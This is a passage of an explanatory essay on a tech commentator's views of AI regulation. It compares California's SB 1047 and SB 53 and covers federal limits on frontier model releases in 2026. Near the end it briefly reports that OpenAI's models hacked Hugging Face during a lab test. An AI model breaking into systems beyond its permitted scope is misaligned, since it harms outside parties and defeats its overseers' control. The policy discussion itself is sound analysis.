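Even if Teare welcomed the veto, he had reason to be less pleased with Newsom's message explaining it. The two could have agreed that how people use AI is what matters, but Newsom took this as a reason to regulate risky uses, and had been signing laws to do so all month. Newsom's warning about smaller models was also awkward for Teare, a startup investor, because the obvious remedy is a law that covers those models too. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill and thought Newsom was wise to veto it, soon warned in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that anyone who got their news only from X might wrongly conclude that the governor had given up on regulating AI.

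## California's 2025 law and Teare's later views on government control of AI

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by Wiener. Newsom had commissioned a report from experts right after the veto, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 as a watered-down attempt to carry out its recommendations without alarming the industry. Dean Ball had put the odds of it becoming law at roughly 75 percent. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

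### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't set how safe a model must be before release. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

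| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
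| Ban on release if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages claim by the Attorney General | Yes | No |

The biggest change was to liability. SB 53 gives the state no claim for damages after a catastrophe, and it mentions due care only in its opening findings, as something safety will partly depend on. It leaves other law in place, so a victim can still sue for ordinary negligence, though such suits are difficult. The developer's published plan might help the victim's case by showing which risks the company knew about.

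The penalties are also much smaller and don't grow with the cost of training. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. But SB 53 is tougher in one respect, because unlike the final SB 1047, it allows penalties for a missing document, a late incident report or a broken promise in the safety plan even if nobody was in danger.

Each developer writes its own plan, so a company can make violations less likely by promising little. The law relies on publicity to prevent this. Anyone can read the plan, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity works only if customers or legislators react to a weak plan.

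SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harms that meet its numerical thresholds. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. The $600 million power grid attack in the earlier example falls below the law's $1 billion threshold, and it would not count even at $2 billion because a person directed it. The law covers a model's help to a human attacker only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

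SB 53 kept whistleblower protection in a reduced form. Its new protections apply to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while SB 1047 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 gives the employees it covers quite strong protection. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

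Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for judging models by their size. SB 53 keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, which makes it even less likely to cover the small, specialised models he had worried about. The legislature conceded in its findings that such models might one day need another law. A new company that raised $2 billion from investors and trained an enormous model before selling anything would also fall below the revenue test. It would only have to provide a basic report on the model, report incidents, be honest about its risks and treat whistleblowers fairly, and the $1 million penalty wouldn't apply to it. SB 1047 would have covered that company in full. SB 53's lighter duties probably did more to make it acceptable to Newsom than any improvement in how it selects models.

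An earlier draft of the 2025 law required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give what a California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of audits among the concessions to opponents, as well as an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That commitment is voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have legally required yearly audits.

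No comment by Teare on SB 53 has turned up. The closest source is a Keen On America episode description from about November 2025, which contrasts four Democratic states pursuing AI rules with a Chinese government loosening its own. That argument comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the wording is probably Keen's.

### Teare on Vance's Paris speech

Teare's opinion of European regulation is much better documented. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Teare discussed the speech with Keen on 15 February, and Keen On America (2025) published the transcript.

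In Teare's account, Vance used his speech to tell Europe's regulators in person that they were ruining their own chances. Teare thought Vance wanted Europe to open up so that American companies could sell to it, and saw no chance that European companies could compete. Teare called it "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech".

He liked it anyway, calling it "a breath of fresh air" in Europe, where people still talked about AI mainly as a danger, though he thought it told Americans nothing new. He complained that European regulation slows everything down and that most American AI developments never launch there. The second claim is exaggerated, since ChatGPT was available across the EU, although companies did hold back some products. The complaint reflected Teare's belief that innovation raises GDP, that GDP correlates with social good, and that anyone who wants people to live well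 therefore has to support growth.

Teare shared Vance's dislike of safety regulation but not his nationalism. Keen assumed Teare would disagree with the venture capitalist Albert Wenger, who had accused Vance of mistaking jingoism for global leadership, but Teare said he agreed with Wenger. He found the American framing "entirely jingoistic", even though AI was global, and thought America's confidence hid its economic decline relative to China.

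The conversation touched on liability only once, when Keen mentioned that the EU had just dropped its AI liability directive, a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Teare attributed this to a general change of mood more than to Vance, and didn't say whether the directive had been a bad idea.

He also said that the main threat to democracy was "unelected bureaucrats blocking progress", and that a state would be more democratic if elected officials could do what they had promised. This could be an argument against letting a state agency reset SB 1047's computing threshold, but it is a poor argument against the bill itself, because elected legislators passed it.

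### "Payback's a bitch, baby"

By 2026 Teare was attacking the AI companies as well as the regulators. In a spring episode he said that "AI is not dangerous". According to Keen's summary in *Just Say It Out Loud*, Teare accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using his warnings as a business strategy to get government backing without government control. Vance had made a similar accusation in Paris, in a part of his speech that Teare hadn't discussed.

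Around the end of June, Teare said the frontier companies had invited the government into the room and it was now behaving as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule, and the product roadmap". In *Payback’s a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen summarized Teare's editorial as arguing that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spent over a year crying wolf to get a regulatory moat, meaning rules that keep competitors out, and had got the government instead.

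Keen introduced the episode by saying that the Commerce Department had told Anthropic and OpenAI they needed approval for their customers. News reports describe two different cases. In early June, the Commerce Department issued export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models for all users. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order. In OpenAI's case, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and said it did so voluntarily. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that OpenAI launched the model to about 20 government-approved organizations, and that on the same day the government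 let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies.

Teare was right that the government influenced who could use GPT-5.6 and, in practice, when everybody else could. His claim about the product roadmap is an exaggeration, because none of these reports suggests that the government told OpenAI what to build. By 8 July the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, and a White House official denied that OpenAI had ever needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

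Teare's explanation of why the government stepped in is shakier. A source told Axios that it did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and both companies' models had become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials might well have reacted to that even if Amodei and Altman had never warned anybody. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, which is odd if it wanted regulation to keep out competitors, although it did ask for federal rules instead. And the restrictions fell on the two companies that supposedly wanted this protection. Teare would say that their plan backfired, but the restrictions show only that the companies didn't get what they wanted, not that they wanted protection from competitors.

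The June controls were in some ways closer to what opponents of SB 1047 had feared than anything in the bill. SB 1047 gave no official the power to choose a developer's customers, and the Attorney General would have needed a court order to stop a release over the developer's objection. The federal government acted through an export order and a request, without published criteria or an appeal process. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Ball, who had campaigned against SB 1047 and later advised the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Someone who mainly fears arbitrary power could conclude that a published statute is the lesser evil, but there is no sign that Teare did.

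The administration was worried about spies and criminals using the models to hack. SB 53 did little to address this because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most attacks that people direct.

### Control and ownership

In late July, Teare argued more generally that government can't keep up with technological change and that officials like Lina Khan treat consumers as children. His example was an incident that week in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a lab test. According to Keen's summary in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Teare's point was that OpenAI caught, stopped and reported the hack faster than any regulator could have.

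That is probably true, but a law like SB 53 requires companies to report certain incidents after finding them, so it doesn't depend on officials finding them first. This matters most when a company would prefer to keep quiet. The example also fits poorly with Teare's claim that the dangers are human, since presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into another company.

The same July summary calls a federal bill requiring a kill switch for AI a cynical attempt by Anthropic and OpenAI to protect their lead. This may be Keen's opinion rather than Teare's. If Teare holds it, he would have had the same complaint about SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

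Teare would therefore probably have been unhappy with SB 1047 even if Congress had written it. Since 2024 he has directed his criticism at Brussels and Washington, and there is no evidence that he has asked for a federal law in place of state ones, as OpenAI did. He might still accept rules on how people use AI while rejecting rules on models. According to Keen On, Teare and Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, agreed in their May 2026 debate that humans might handle the technology irresponsibly. The obvious response would be to regulate irresponsible uses, but Teare doesn't seem to have proposed that. He is at least as hostile to Khan, whose agency mostly policed how companies behaved, as he is to rules on models. Humans also train models and decide whether to release them, so his concern about irresponsible humans applies to developers too.

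A general distrust of government control fits Teare's statements best. Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026) describes his ideal society as one in which governance shrinks toward irrelevance as people's needs are met. This continues the view of history that Keen attributed to him in 2024. His distrust doesn't seem to depend on party, since he praised Trump's vice president in February 2025 and attacked the same administration's controls sixteen months later. His accusation that AI companies exaggerate danger to win favourable rules is new compared with what survives from 2024.

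Teare does want the public to own part of the industry. According to Keen in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Teare proposed that private companies rather than governments should supply AI, but that every important AI company should put some of its shares into a "Human Wealth Fund" for all citizens, modelled on Norway's. Altman had proposed something similar. Keen repeated a rumour that the government's share was 50 percent, but Morin (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a share of roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion.

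That is more than 400 times the $100 million maximum penalty under SB 1047 for a first violation on a billion-dollar training run. If Teare's fund were compulsory, the state would take far more from AI companies than Wiener ever proposed. A voluntary fund would depend on the goodwill of executives whom Teare accuses of raising false alarms for profit.
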